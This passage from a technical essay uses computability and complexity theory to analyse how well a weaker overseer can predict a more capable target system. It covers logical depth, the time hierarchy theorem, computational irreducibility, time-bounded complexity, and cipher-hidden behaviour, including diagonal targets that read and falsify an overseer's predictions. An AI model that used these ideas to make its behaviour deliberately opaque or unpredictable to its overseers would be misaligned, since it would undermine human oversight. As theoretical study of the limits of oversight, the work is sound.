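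The law also has a version for infinite sequences. A sequence is strongly deep if, for every computable time limit t(n) and every significance level, its first n items are more than t(n) deep for all but finitely many n. The halting sequence, which lists for each program in turn whether it ever stops, is strongly deep. Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, give a short proof of the law for these sequences. They also prove that a program with access to endless coin tosses has probability zero of producing a strongly deep sequence, however long it takes. Programs without coin tosses never produce one, since no computable sequence is strongly deep. Strong depth therefore cannot separate an overseer from any target that people could build. Only depth beyond a particular time limit can do that, and Bienvenu and Porter show that a program with coin tosses can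 produce sequences of this kind with positive probability.

### What the law implies for an overseer

Suppose a target's behaviour is a d-deep string with s bits of significance, and the overseer starts with shallow information, a k-bit program and time for far fewer than d steps. The slow growth law then limits the overseer's chance of writing down the whole string in advance to at most about 2 to the power −(s − k), so it will almost certainly fail if s is much larger than k.

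An overseer who has the target's code may still need a long computation to predict what it does. Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if a computer that receives it as input begins a long computation that eventually stops. An ambitious object determines the result of the computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out, and it may be shallow. For example, the shortest program for a deep string is ambitious but shallow. It is incompressible, so a program that prints it verbatim is a fast and plausible explanation of it. AlphaZero's source code is also ambitious, and an overseer who has read every line of it could still need to run millions of practice games to learn how the trained program plays.

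An overseer who only needs to be right most of the time has an easier task. Let p be a predictor that is wrong on a fraction ε of an n-bit string. As with program length, running p and correcting its mistakes from a list reproduces the string, using about |p| + nH(ε) bits. If this takes fewer than d steps, depth requires the combined program to be compressible by at least s bits. What remains after compression still determines the string, so it must have at least about K(x) bits. Therefore, ignoring small terms,

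K(x) + s ≤ |p| + nH(ε).

Without a time limit, the left side was only K(x). The extra s bits are closely related to computational depth, the difference between a string's description length with and without a time limit. If K(x) for the endgame extract is 50,000 bits, s is 200,000 bits and the overseer's program is 20,000 bits long, the overseer must be wrong on at least 3.7% of the positions, compared with 0.3% if it had unlimited time. This bound still allows the overseer to be right on about 96% of the positions.

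The errors may also all come early, as they do when a target repeats one block forever. If the block is very deep, the behaviour is too, since copying a string hardly changes its depth. But an overseer that has seen the whole block can predict the rest. The slow growth law does not prevent this, because the history the overseer has watched is already deep, so it no longer starts from shallow information.

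### Single decisions

No single yes-or-no decision is deep, however much computation it took. The programs "print 1" and "print 0" are both fast and only a few bits long, so neither contains enough redundancy to give the answer any significance. According to Bennett, one can set a particle moving in a finitely complicated box so that it enters a marked region if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. Working out whether the particle will enter the region might take longer than the age of the universe, but the answer is one bit and therefore shallow.

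An overseer can guess a one-bit decision and be right half the time, so the slow growth law cannot rule out success. Bennett said that a message typically needs a few thousand bits for depth to be meaningful, about enough to program one simple universal computer to simulate another. Depth can therefore show that an overseer will fail to reproduce a long record of decisions, but it doesn't help an overseer predict whether a system will take one particular dangerous action.

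### Shallow targets that are hard to predict

Low logical depth does not guarantee that an overseer can predict a target. A target that chooses each move by tossing a coin is shallow, but no overseer can predict its moves better than chance.

The pseudorandom generator is a harder case for logical depth. Its output is as shallow as coin tosses, because the generator and its seed form a short, fast program, but an overseer without the seed cannot predict that output in any reasonable time.

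Depth misses this difficulty because it measures the time needed to get from a description to the string. An overseer who sees only past behaviour has to go the other way, from the string to a description. Bennett calls an object *cryptic* if finding a nearly shortest program for it from the object itself takes a great deal of computation. Crypticity therefore matters more to this overseer than depth. One-way functions, which are quick to compute but infeasible to invert, would produce cryptic objects if they exist, and encryption relies on the same difference between computing and inverting. A pseudorandom string is shallow but cryptic, while the digits of π may be somewhat deeper but are easy to recognise.

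### Depth relative to what the overseer knows

An overseer with a copy of the endgame table can predict perfect play at once, however long the table took to compute. A physicist in the audience for *Complexity in the Universe* raised a similar objection by asking about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett answered that the stored genome should count as part of the program. If it counts as part of the computer, the computer is no longer simple, and depth measured on it no longer reflects how much work it took to produce the genome.

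The relevant measure for an overseer is *relative depth*, the work that remains after it has used everything it has stored. A string y is deep relative to z if every nearly shortest program that computes y from z is slow. The proof of the slow growth law still works when every program has access to z, so an overseer that knows z cannot quickly produce a string that is deep relative to z. Measured this way, the gap depends on the overseer as well as the target. For example, the endgame extract is deep relative to the rules alone but shallow relative to the full table.

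Relative depth can also be large when neither string is deep. Take a deep string x and a list r of coin tosses of the same length. Flip each bit of x where r has a 1, and call the result y. Then r and y each look like coin tosses and are almost certainly shallow, but anyone who has both can quickly recover x, so the pair is deep. An overseer who inspects r and y separately will find nothing unusual in either.

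Bennett calls an object *wise* if it is deep and makes a large family of other deep objects shallow relative to it. The halting sequence is wise, although its first n items contain only about log₂ n bits of information. Someone who knows how many of the first n programs stop can recover all n items by running the programs until that many have stopped. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz explain in *Computational Depth and Reducibility* that access to the halting sequence allows a machine to compute each item of any computable sequence quickly. Access to a random sequence, which contains far more information, allows this only for sequences that are already easy for a machine that can toss coins. Their main theorem is that a sequence must be strongly deep if it helps to compute more than a negligible share of the computable sequences within some fixed, computable time limit.

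A useful store of answers therefore takes a long time to compute, but it can be acquired quickly by copying, which the slow growth law does not limit. In Bennett's example, a flask of sterile nutrient would take geological time to come alive on its own, but a single bacterium can quickly fill it with descendants. In the same way, a weak overseer can catch up with a much stronger system if it receives a copy of what that system has already worked out.

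Partial knowledge may help much less. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) proves that the depth of a pair of strings is roughly the larger of the depth of the first and the depth of the second relative to the first. The result needs some technical conditions and measures depth on a very coarse scale. Let the first string be the overseer's knowledge and the second the target's behaviour. If the behaviour is deeper than the knowledge, then by the slow growth law the pair is at least as deep as the behaviour. The knowledge is too shallow to account for this, so the behaviour must be about as deep relative to the knowledge as it is on its own. On this scale, knowledge shallower than the behaviour does not help the overseer predict it.

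### Proving that a string is deep

We can in principle prove that a string is deep, but there is no general way to prove that one is shallow. To show that a string is d-deep with s bits of significance, we run every program of up to d bits for d steps. Longer programs do not matter, because a machine cannot read more than d bits in d steps. For each program that outputs the string, we then look for a description of the program that is at least s bits shorter. If the string is that deep, we eventually find one for every such program, although Bennett notes that the effort is exponential.

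To show that the string is shallow, we would have to find a fast program that outputs it and prove that the program cannot be compressed by s bits. The proof requires a lower bound on the program's Kolmogorov complexity. No general method provides one, because a string that looks like noise may be the output of a short program that runs for a very long time.

Bennett constructs strings that are guaranteed to be deep. For some N of at least a few thousand, a program simulates all computations of fewer than 2ᴺ steps. For each N-bit string, it calculates the chance that a randomly typed program outputs that string within that time. It then prints the first string whose chance is below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist, because the chances sum to at most one, and the sum would be larger if all 2ᴺ strings reached that value. The printing program needs only about log₂ N + c bits, for a constant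 c, so the string's chance is much higher without a time limit. The string is therefore 2ᴺ steps deep with about N/2 − log₂ N − c bits of significance. This is another diagonal argument, in which the target simulates every fast computation and outputs a string they are unlikely to produce. Bennett calls the procedure "utterly nonphysical" because its running time is doubly exponential in N.

Proving depth is much harder for strings that arise in practice. A machine with N bits of memory can run for about 2ᴺ steps before it repeats itself, so it might be able to generate very deep strings. But nobody has proved that such long computations are computationally irreducible, meaning that they have no shortcuts. Every problem that a machine can solve with a modest amount of memory may also have a fast solution. Most complexity theorists doubt this, and the existence of strong pseudorandom generators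 would refute it. Until someone settles the question, claims that a particular chess program or physical system produces very deep behaviour rest on conjecture.

### Sophistication

Logical depth separates structure from noise by measuring computation time, whereas Kolmogorov proposed doing so by counting bits. A sequence of n coin tosses has a complexity of about n bits, and so does a list showing which programs shorter than n bits ever stop, but only the list has complicated structure.

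We capture the difference by splitting a short description of a string x into a program p, which represents the string's regularities, and data d, which represents everything else. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that outputs x when given some d with |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + s. The program must also stop on every input. Otherwise p could always be a fixed interpreter, with all the structure in d, and every string would have low sophistication. Coin tosses have sophistication close to zero because p only has to copy d.

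Sophistication and depth measure nearly the same thing. In *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) convert running times into bits. They replace a time of t steps with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then stops. On this scale the two measures differ only by terms that grow with the logarithm of the string's length. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) finds the same curve in Bennett's work on depth and in two separate lines of Kolmogorov's research. Bédard shows that the agreement fails when both measures are taken relative to a further string that contains information about which programs stop. Sophistication is also unstable, since for some strings a small increase in s lowers it by three quarters of the string's length.

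The conversion makes sophistication almost useless for comparing real overseers with real targets. If everything in the universe results from simple laws, chance and at most 10¹²⁰ steps of computation, then by the slow growth law nothing in it is likely to be much deeper than that. A program of a few hundred bits can count to 10¹²⁰ and stop, so on the converted scale the depth of any ordinary object would be at most a few hundred bits. This range would include a strong chess program's games, a beginner's games and the digits of π.

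Highly sophisticated strings do exist, and the most extreme, whose properties Bédard describes, are called antistochastic. If such a string has a million bits and a complexity of 600,000, any 600,000 of its bits, together with a few bits of advice, determine the other 400,000. But every program that outputs the string and is substantially shorter than a million bits must run for at least as long as the slowest program of about 600,000 bits that ever stops. An overseer that had seen the first 600,000 bits would have nearly all the information it needed to predict the rest, but with a short program and any realistic amount of time, it could do hardly better than chance.

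## Running time when the overseer has the code

An overseer with the target's program and all its inputs needs only an interpreter to reproduce what the target does. If q is the program and inputs together, and x is the behaviour they produce, then

K(x | q) ≤ c,

where K(x | q) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given q, and c is the interpreter's length. The bound is the same for a thermostat and a superintelligence. Once the overseer has the code, program length cannot separate the two parties, and what the overseer may still lack is the time to run it. (It may also lack memory, but a run of t steps needs at most about t cells of it.)

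Having the code and its inputs makes most of the test strings easy to predict, because the inputs include any coin tosses and secret seeds. Only the chess program may remain hard to predict, if it searches more positions than the overseer can.

Running another machine's program takes longer than running one's own. The extra time is usually measured on Turing machines, which read and write symbols on one or more tapes. *On Average Time Hierarchies* (Goldmann, Grape and Hastad, 1997) uses a 1966 theorem by Hennie and Stearns that a two-tape machine can simulate t steps of a machine with more tapes in at most αt log₂ t steps, where α does not depend on t. Simulating a million steps therefore takes at most about 20α million steps. If the simulating machine has two more tapes than the machine it simulates, the logarithm can be removed, but the remaining constant can then grow with the square of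 the program's length.

An overseer with this much extra time can predict any target whose code and inputs it has.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs with more time can compute more. *Time Hierarchies* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2007) gives the tighter 1966 version, which we can restate as a result about prediction. Each target answers yes or no to questions written as strings of n bits. Let t(n) and T(n) be two time limits, where a machine can compute T(n) quickly enough to use it as a clock. If T(n) grows faster than t(n) log t(n), there is a target that answers every question within about T(n) steps, and every overseer limited to t(n) steps mispredicts infinitely many of its answers. This includes overseers that have the target's code built in.

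To prove it, we build a target that reads the beginning of each question x as a program M, runs M on x, and gives the opposite of M's answer. If x does not begin with a program, or if the target has not finished after T(n) steps, the target answers no.

Suppose an overseer M makes a prediction for every question within t(n) steps. Take a question that consists of M's own program followed by filler. If the filler is long enough, T(n) exceeds the time needed to simulate M, so the target can run the simulation and then give a different answer from the one M predicted. This works for any sufficiently long filler, so M is wrong on infinitely many questions.

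The target that generates Legg's diagonal sequence contains one predictor's program and defeats that predictor. Here, a single target defeats every overseer that runs within the time limit, because it reads the overseer's program from the question.

As an example, give the overseer n² steps and the target n³, and suppose α is 50.

| Length of question, n | Overseer's limit, n² | Steps to simulate the overseer | Target's limit, n³ |
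|---|---|---|---|
| 500 bits | 250,000 | 224 million | 125 million |
| 1,000 bits | 1 million | 997 million | 1 billion |
| 10,000 bits | 100 million | 133 billion | 1 trillion |

At 500 bits, the target may run out of time and answer no, which the overseer can predict. From 1,000 bits onwards, the target can always finish simulating the overseer and give the opposite of the predicted answer.

Stored advice does not help the overseer much. Fortnow and Santhanam describe a version of the theorem in which the overseer gets the best possible n − log₂ n bits of advice for each question length n, or about 990 bits for questions of 1,000 bits. The overseer still makes a mistake at every sufficiently large length.

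The theorem also limits general methods of prediction. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that no universal machine can be sped up by more than a few factors of log n, because it would then predict the target above too quickly. A smaller advantage for the target, such as ten times the overseer's time, does not prevent prediction. An engineer can rebuild a Turing machine with a larger alphabet of symbols to do the work of ten steps in one, so for each such target, some program within the overseer's limit matches it.

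### Whether both parties can finish

The philosopher Michael Scriven published an informal argument of this kind in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* in 1965, the same year as Hartmanis and Stearns. He imagined a person who must choose between two options and wants only to do what a predictor has not predicted. The chooser has the same data, laws and computing power as the predictor, so they can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that such a choice is unpredictable in principle, even if physics is deterministic and no matter how much the predictor can know or calculate.

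Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument assumes both the predictor and the chooser have enough time to finish. The time each needs depends on how long the other calculates. However long one takes, the other can finish if given enough additional time, but it does not follow that both can have enough time in the same contest.

Suppose the chooser has 1,000 steps and the predictor has 5,000, which is enough to simulate the chooser. The chooser would need more than 5,000 steps to work out the prediction by simulating the predictor, so it runs out of time, and the predictor can foresee what it does then. If the chooser has 25,000 steps instead, it can finish its simulation, but the predictor can't. Lewis and Richardson's objection seems decisive. The choice is unpredictable only to a predictor with too little time, as in the hierarchy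 theorem.

An overseer that announces its prediction loses this advantage. A simple circuit can switch a lamp off whenever the announcement is "on" and on whenever it is "off". Every announced prediction will then be wrong, although anyone with the wiring diagram can say in advance how the lamp will respond to each announcement. A target that can read the overseer's predictions therefore needs little computing power to make them wrong.

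### Lloyd's argument about free will

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses the hierarchy theorem to explain why people feel that their decisions are open until they make them. Lloyd numbers all possible deciders and all yes-or-no problems, and arranges them in a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. Each entry is that decider's answer to the problem, or no if it hasn't answered within a time limit T. The limit makes every entry computable, which avoids the halting problem.

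Suppose a general method could compute any entry within the limit. Then a decider could use the method on each problem k to compute decider k's answer, and give the opposite. This decider also works within the limit, so it has its own row, numbered g. On problem g, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any general method of predicting deciders must therefore sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. The same reasoning applies to a decider that tries to predict itself, and Lloyd concludes that people usually have to go through their deliberations to learn what they will decide.

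Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached a similar conclusion by assuming a simpler predictor. Lloyd assumes a faster one, which the contradiction requires. But Lloyd is wrong to add that predicting people takes, "on average", at least as much computation as they put into deciding. The proof only shows that a general method must sometimes take that long. It does not rule out a quick method that works for one person.

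Lloyd provides a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife knew every time what he would order.

### How often the overseer must be wrong

The theorem's proof guarantees errors on only a tiny fraction of questions. Goldmann and colleagues calculate that if the overseer's program has m bits, the questions that begin with that program make up about 2 to the power −(m + 2) of all questions. For a program of 1,000 bits, this is less than one in 10³⁰¹, so an overseer that met questions at random would almost certainly never see one.

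Other targets are much harder to predict. In *Randomness and the density of hard problems* (1983), Robert Wilber constructed targets for which every program within a given time limit gives the wrong answer to half of all questions. Computing these targets takes only slightly longer than the limit. Wilber used the same technique to generate sequences of zeros and ones that look random to every prediction algorithm within the limit, and generating them also takes only slightly longer.

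Goldreich and Wigderson's *On Pseudorandomness with respect to Deterministic Observers* (2000) gives a short proof of a result of this kind, with a larger gap in time. There are N = 2ⁿ questions of n bits, so a table of N yes-or-no answers describes everything the target does at that length. The proof starts from a list of N² such tables, built so that in a table picked at random, each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and any two answers are independent.

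By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how far a total is likely to stray from its average, the fraction of tables that agree with any one overseer on more than ½ + ε of the questions is less than 1/(ε²N). If there are at most ε²N overseers, these fractions add up to less than 1, so the list contains at least one table that no overseer predicts this well. The target searches the list for such a table and takes its answers from there.

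Goldreich and Wigderson set ε to 2^(−n/3), which makes ε²N equal to 2^(n/3). With questions of 30 bits, the target can defeat about a thousand overseers, so that none is right on more than 50.1% of the billion or so questions. As n increases, the target can defeat more overseers, and eventually it defeats every program that runs within 2ⁿ steps. The number of steps the target itself needs is about a fixed power of 2ⁿ. Having the target's code does not help the overseer, because it has no time to carry out the target's search.

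The proof covers only overseers that do not toss coins. A target can defeat a coin-tossing overseer by trying every possible sequence of tosses, but 100 tosses would require about 10³⁰ runs. The target would be faster if it also tossed coins and estimated which prediction the overseer is more likely to make. However, when the overseer is almost equally likely to predict yes or no, the target's answer varies from run to run, so the overseer has no definite answer to get wrong.

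Because of this difficulty, nobody has proved a tight hierarchy theorem for randomised programs that must give a clear answer to every question. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) explains that the known versions either give the programs one bit of advice for each question length or allow some questions to have no clear answer. *A note on a hierarchy theorem for promise-BPTIME* (He, 2025) proves the second version, which many researchers had assumed without a complete proof. The lack of a tight theorem is not evidence that coin tosses would help an overseer much.

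### Hard to answer with certainty, easy to guess

Goldmann and colleagues wanted hard problems they could describe explicitly, without a complicated diagonal argument. In their main example, each n-bit question consists of a short string x, about c log₂ n bits long for a chosen constant c, and a longer string y. The answer is yes if no program of at most log₂ |x| bits, where |x| is the length of x, can produce x from y within T(n) steps. The target can find the answer by trying all these programs, which takes about T(n) log n (log log n)² steps.

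Any program that always answers correctly must take at least about T(n)/(nᶜ log T(n)) steps on all but a fraction (2c log₂ n)/nᶜ of the questions. To prove this, suppose a program were faster on a larger fraction. Then for some y, it would quickly answer yes for at least one x. A short search program could take y, try every x, and output the first that gets a quick yes. But the search program would itself be a short, fast way to produce that x from y, so the correct answer would be no.

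A fast overseer can still be right about almost every question, because the answer is no only if one of the short programs produces x, and there are few short programs. With n = 1,024 and c = 2, x has 20 bits and about a million possible values. The answer is no for at most 40 of them, so an overseer that always predicts yes, without reading the question, is right more than 99.996% of the time. Being certain of the answer still takes a long time for almost every question.

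The paper also describes targets that output many bits, and a fast overseer makes mistakes about these targets on most inputs. The target divides its input into l blocks. If block i begins with a program, the target runs that program on the whole input and makes its own i-th output bit the opposite of the program's. An overseer with time limit T must get at least one bit wrong on a fraction 1 − aˡ of inputs, where a is slightly less than one and depends on the overseer's program. This requires the target's time limit to grow faster than l times T log T.

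For an overseer with a 20-bit program, a is about 1 − 1/4,200,000, and l must reach about three million before the proof guarantees an error on half of all inputs. Even then, it guarantees only one wrong bit in three million.

### Computational irreducibility

All these targets were designed to be hard to predict or compute. A chess program is designed to play well, and the hierarchy theorem does not show that predicting it takes as long as running it. In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that there is no shortcut for predicting many systems, even ones nobody designed to be unpredictable. He called these systems computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do after n steps is to work through the steps.

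Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. In one called rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Writing black as 1 and white as 0, a single black cell develops as follows:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1101111 |

Row n has 2n + 1 cells, so computing the first thousand rows takes about a million updates. The pattern soon looks random, and *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) reports no known shortcut for computing an arbitrary cell. Rule 158 is just as simple to state and takes as many updates to simulate, but its rows follow a repeating pattern, and anyone who has noticed it can write down the 2,001 cells of row 1,000 directly.

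Zwirn and Delahaye tried to define Wolfram's idea of irreducibility. They rejected a definition based on program length, because an automaton that just adds a black cell at each end of the row would satisfy it. They also rejected logical depth, since a system that outputs a single 0 or 1 at each step never has a deep output. Irreducibility has to be a property of the whole sequence of states.

Let f(n) be the system's state after n steps. An *enumeration* is a program that computes f(1), f(2), …, f(n) in order, and T(n) is the time the fastest enumeration takes. A program *approximates* an enumeration if it produces intermediate results r₁, r₂, … in order, and a second program can convert each rᵢ into f(i) in negligible time compared with T(i)/i, the average time per state. The function f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes it approximates an enumeration. If the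 definition didn't allow for conversion, a program that simulated the cellular automaton rule 30 with the colours swapped would count as a shortcut.

They prove that if f is irreducible, no program computes f(n) faster than the fastest enumeration by more than a constant factor. Inserting the conversion after each intermediate result turns any program for f into an enumeration, which must take at least about T(n) steps. The n conversions together take negligible time compared with T(n), so nearly all of those steps must come from the original program.

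The proof is short because the definition already requires every program to follow nearly the same path as the simulation. It is much harder to show that any function meets the definition. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, say it is unclear how many functions meet it, and Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, calls the existence of even one an open problem.

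Zwirn and Delahaye suggested the function 2ⁿ, written in decimal, as a candidate for computational irreducibility, but it fails because there is a shortcut. We can compute 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with nine squarings and five doublings, skipping most of the smaller powers. The result has 302 digits, while enumerating every power up to it means writing about 150,000. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, describes the same shortcut for powers of three. A system may seem to require every step only because nobody has found a similar shortcut for it.

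In a related conjecture that does not depend on speed, Krumm and Müller propose that for most programs, any universal machine that reproduces the output does so by some form of step-by-step simulation. They imagine a computer that scans a cook's apartment and brain in the evening and works out what he will make for breakfast. The cook may choose an omelette with maple syrup because he remembers his late Canadian wife. They ask whether every successful simulation must contain something that corresponds to this memory, even if the simulation finishes long after breakfast. If the conjecture is true, an overseer usually could not predict a system from its code without recreating its reasoning. Standard textbook universal machines do simulate programs step by step, but Krumm and Müller could not prove that all universal machines must.

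### Missing lower bounds

To show that an overseer has too little time to predict a particular target, we would have to prove a lower bound, meaning that no program can compute the target's behaviour within the time limit. No such proof exists for most natural systems and most useful programs. For row n of rule 30, the obvious lower bound is the time needed to write down 2n + 1 cells, while simulation takes about n² updates.

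Chess on larger boards is an exception. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to work out who wins from a given position on an n × n board grows exponentially with n. Chess positions can encode other long computations, so a fast method for finding the winner would contradict the hierarchy theorem. The result concerns perfect play from the hardest positions as the board grows, so it does not give a minimum time for predicting a particular program's moves on the ordinary board.

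Expert opinion about how fast a problem can be solved is an unreliable substitute for a proof. Around 1960, Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, but the student Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a method that needs only about n to the power 1.585. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated multiplication algorithm that takes very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse*. According to a note by the mathematician David Harvey, researchers had widely believed that n log n was the best possible.

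Some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum constructed problems where, for every program that solves the problem, another solves it much faster. Zwirn notes that these problems are artificial and that researchers generally expect natural ones to have a best algorithm, up to a constant factor.

An overseer may also be able to guess an output without running the target or analysing its code. Zenil and colleagues ran all 2,985,984 Turing machines of one small size on 21 inputs, stopping each run after 1,000 steps. They then used a program that looks for formulas to fill in the missing outputs from the finished ones. For example, given 3, 6, 9, 12, a gap and 18, the program infers 15. A correct guess lets the predictor skip the rest of the run, although it has no proof that the pattern continues.

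Lower bounds on time alone cannot apply to a single run, because once the output is known, a program can store it and print it quickly. The hierarchy theorem avoids this by using infinitely many questions, which no finite program can answer from a stored list. For a target that produces only a finite amount of behaviour, we have to count the bits the overseer's program would need to store as well as its running time.

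## Description length with a time limit

Putting a time limit on program length takes account of both the bits an overseer stores and the steps it takes.

### A fixed time limit

The time-bounded description length of a string x, written Kᵗ(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Raising t never increases Kᵗ(x), because a program that meets a tight limit also meets a looser one. Unlike K, Kᵗ is computable, since we can run every program shorter than x for t steps and see which ones output x. For a million-bit string, though, the number of programs to try is about 2 to the power of a million.

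Suppose a target carries out a long search and records the results as a string of a million bits. A 1,000-bit program can produce the string in 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion), but the shortest program that produces it within 2³⁰ steps (about a billion) is roughly a million bits long. The string's description length is therefore roughly a million bits for an overseer limited to 2³⁰ steps, the same as for a million coin tosses, and 1,000 bits for an overseer allowed 2⁴⁰ steps.

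Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues prove in *Computational Depth* that strings with such a gap exist. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ programs of n − 2 bits or less, so more than half of all n-bit strings have no program this short that finishes within 2ⁿ steps. A longer-running program can find the first 2^(n/1000) of these strings in dictionary order by running all the short programs for 2ⁿ steps and listing the n-bit strings that none of them prints. To print one string from the list, it needs only the string's position, which takes n/1,000 bits, and a few bits for n. With n equal to a million, K is therefore about 1,000 bits, while Kᵗ is at least 999,999. However, this program takes far longer than 2⁴⁰ steps, and nobody has proved that a gap this large can occur when the short program runs for so few steps, so it is a plausible assumption that the search string has one.

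A high Kᵗ limits prediction in the same way as a high K. If a predictor p spends at most t steps on the whole string and is wrong on a fraction ε of its n bits, then, ignoring small terms,

Kᵗ(x) ≤ |p| + nH(ε).

If the overseer has a 20,000-bit program and 2³⁰ steps, then for the search string H(ε) must be at least 0.98 and ε at least 0.417. The overseer can therefore predict at most 58% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Program length alone gives no bound here, because K is only 1,000 bits.

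Having the target's code does not help this overseer, because the code easily fits into the overseer's 20,000 bits and the bound already covers every program of that length. In general, an overseer that has the code q should use Kᵗ(x | q), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps when given q. For the search string, this length is still about 999,000 bits.

### Levin complexity

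To use Kᵗ, we have to choose a time limit. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, has no fixed limit and adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that output x, where |p| is the length of p in bits and t is its running time.

The search string has a Kt of 1,000 + 40 = 1,040. Another million-bit string, the quick string, has a shortest program of 1,050 bits that prints it in 2²⁰ steps, about the time it takes to write down a million bits. Its Kt is 1,070, so the search string counts as the simpler of the two, even though an overseer with both programs and 2³⁰ steps could print only the quick string. Kt adds only 20 bits, less than three characters of code, for a millionfold increase in running time.

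The logarithm of running time in Kt makes it a measure of how long it takes to find a program. In round i, Levin's search runs every program of |p| ≤ i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so the 1,000-bit program gets its 2⁴⁰ steps in round 1,040. The search finds a program that outputs x within a constant times 2^Kt steps (Silva 2026, *The program is still there*). Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the search time. One more bit of length doubles the number of candidates, which adds as much work as doubling the running time of each. An overseer without the code would need about 2¹⁰⁴⁰ steps to find the program for the search string, while one that already has the code doesn't need to search.

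### The speed prior

The same penalty for time appears in a method of prediction. Solomonoff's theory gives each program p a weight of 2^(−|p|). In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior* that also penalises slow programs, with weights that are in effect 2^(−2|p|)/t, where t is the program's running time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a variant with weights of 2^(−|p|)/t, which equals 2^(−(|p| + log t)). The probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all programs that output it. Strings that no program can output within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

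A predictor that always picks the more probable next bit under this variant makes at most Kt(x) mistakes on x. Whenever it is wrong, the bit that occurred had a probability of at most one half, so after m mistakes the probability of the whole string is at most 2⁻ᵐ. The best program alone contributes 2^(−Kt(x)) to that probability, so m cannot exceed Kt(x). On the search string, the predictor would make at most 1,040 mistakes in a million bits.

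However, the probabilities take a long time to compute. A program runs in *polynomial time* if, on an input of length n, it takes fewer steps than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time program can approximate either speed prior closely. If one could, a target could use it to output whichever bit the prior made less likely. This target would also run in polynomial time, so its Kt would grow only with log n and the predictor would make few mistakes. But the target is built to make every prediction wrong, which is a contradiction. This is another diagonal argument, of the kind Legg expected for measures that count time.

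### Computational depth

Antunes and colleagues define the *computational depth* of x for a time limit t as Kᵗ(x) − K(x), the number of bits by which the time limit lengthens the shortest description. For the search string, the depth is 999,000 bits at a limit of 2³⁰ steps and zero at 2⁴⁰. A string of coin tosses has a depth of about zero at any limit long enough to copy it.

Under the simpler definition of logical depth, a string x is more than t steps deep at significance level s exactly when Kᵗ(x) − K(x) is greater than s. Computational depth is this difference, the number of surplus bits, at a fixed time limit t, whereas logical depth is the smallest t for which the difference is at most s.

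### A cipher with a hidden key

A cipher scrambles messages in a way that depends on a secret number, the key. Suppose a target chooses a 256-bit key by tossing coins, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the standard cipher AES-256, and outputs the results. Each number becomes a 128-bit block, so 7,813 blocks are enough for a million bits. The overseer knows the cipher and the procedure but not the key.

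If the program for the cipher takes 5,000 bits, then the program, the key and the number of blocks together describe the output completely in about 5,300 bits, so K is at most 5,300. The same bound holds for Kᵗ with a limit of 2³⁰ steps, because the encryption takes a laptop a fraction of a second, and Kt is at most 5,330. The output's computational depth is at most 5,300 bits, about half a percent of the output's length. This fits the slow growth law, since a fast process with a 5,000-bit program can add little more than 5,000 bits of significance to a shallow key.

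By all these measures, the output is simple. But if the cipher is secure, an overseer that has seen 999,999 bits of it can predict the last one barely better than chance. The first 300 bits almost certainly fit only one key, and so determine everything that follows, because a wrong key has a chance of about 2⁻³⁰⁰ of matching them and there are only 2²⁵⁶ keys. But the overseer has no practical way to find that key. Trying all of them at 10¹⁸ a second would take more than 10⁵¹ years. A cipher is secure if no method does much better than trying every key, and nobody has proved that any cipher of this kind is secure.

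The speed prior has the same problem. A predictor that used it would make at most 5,330 mistakes on the cipher's output, so it would be right more than 99% of the time. Filan and colleagues show that an algorithm can compute Schmidhuber's version in polynomial time on any sequence that a polynomial-time program generates. But their bound on the number of steps contains the factor 2^(2|p|), where |p| is the length of the generating program, and the key alone makes this factor at least 2⁵¹².

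A program well within the limits of an overseer with 20,000 bits can predict the cipher, whereas the argument about Deep Blue concluded that no program within the overseer's limits could predict the target. The program contains the key, has about 5,300 bits and runs within 2³⁰ steps. For each key, a different program of this kind predicts perfectly. Security means only that no single fast program succeeds for more than a tiny share of the keys. A short, fast program for predicting a target may therefore exist without anyone being able to find it.

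Access to the code does not always solve this. A target's code might contain a scrambled copy of a 40-bit password, which the target recovers by trying all 2⁴⁰ possibilities and then uses as a cipher key. A program with the password built in can print the output quickly, so Kᵗ is low at 2³⁰ steps, whether or not the program is given the target's code. But an overseer that has read all the code and can run only 2³⁰ steps can test fewer than one in a thousand of the possible passwords.

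### Fast tests and next-bit prediction

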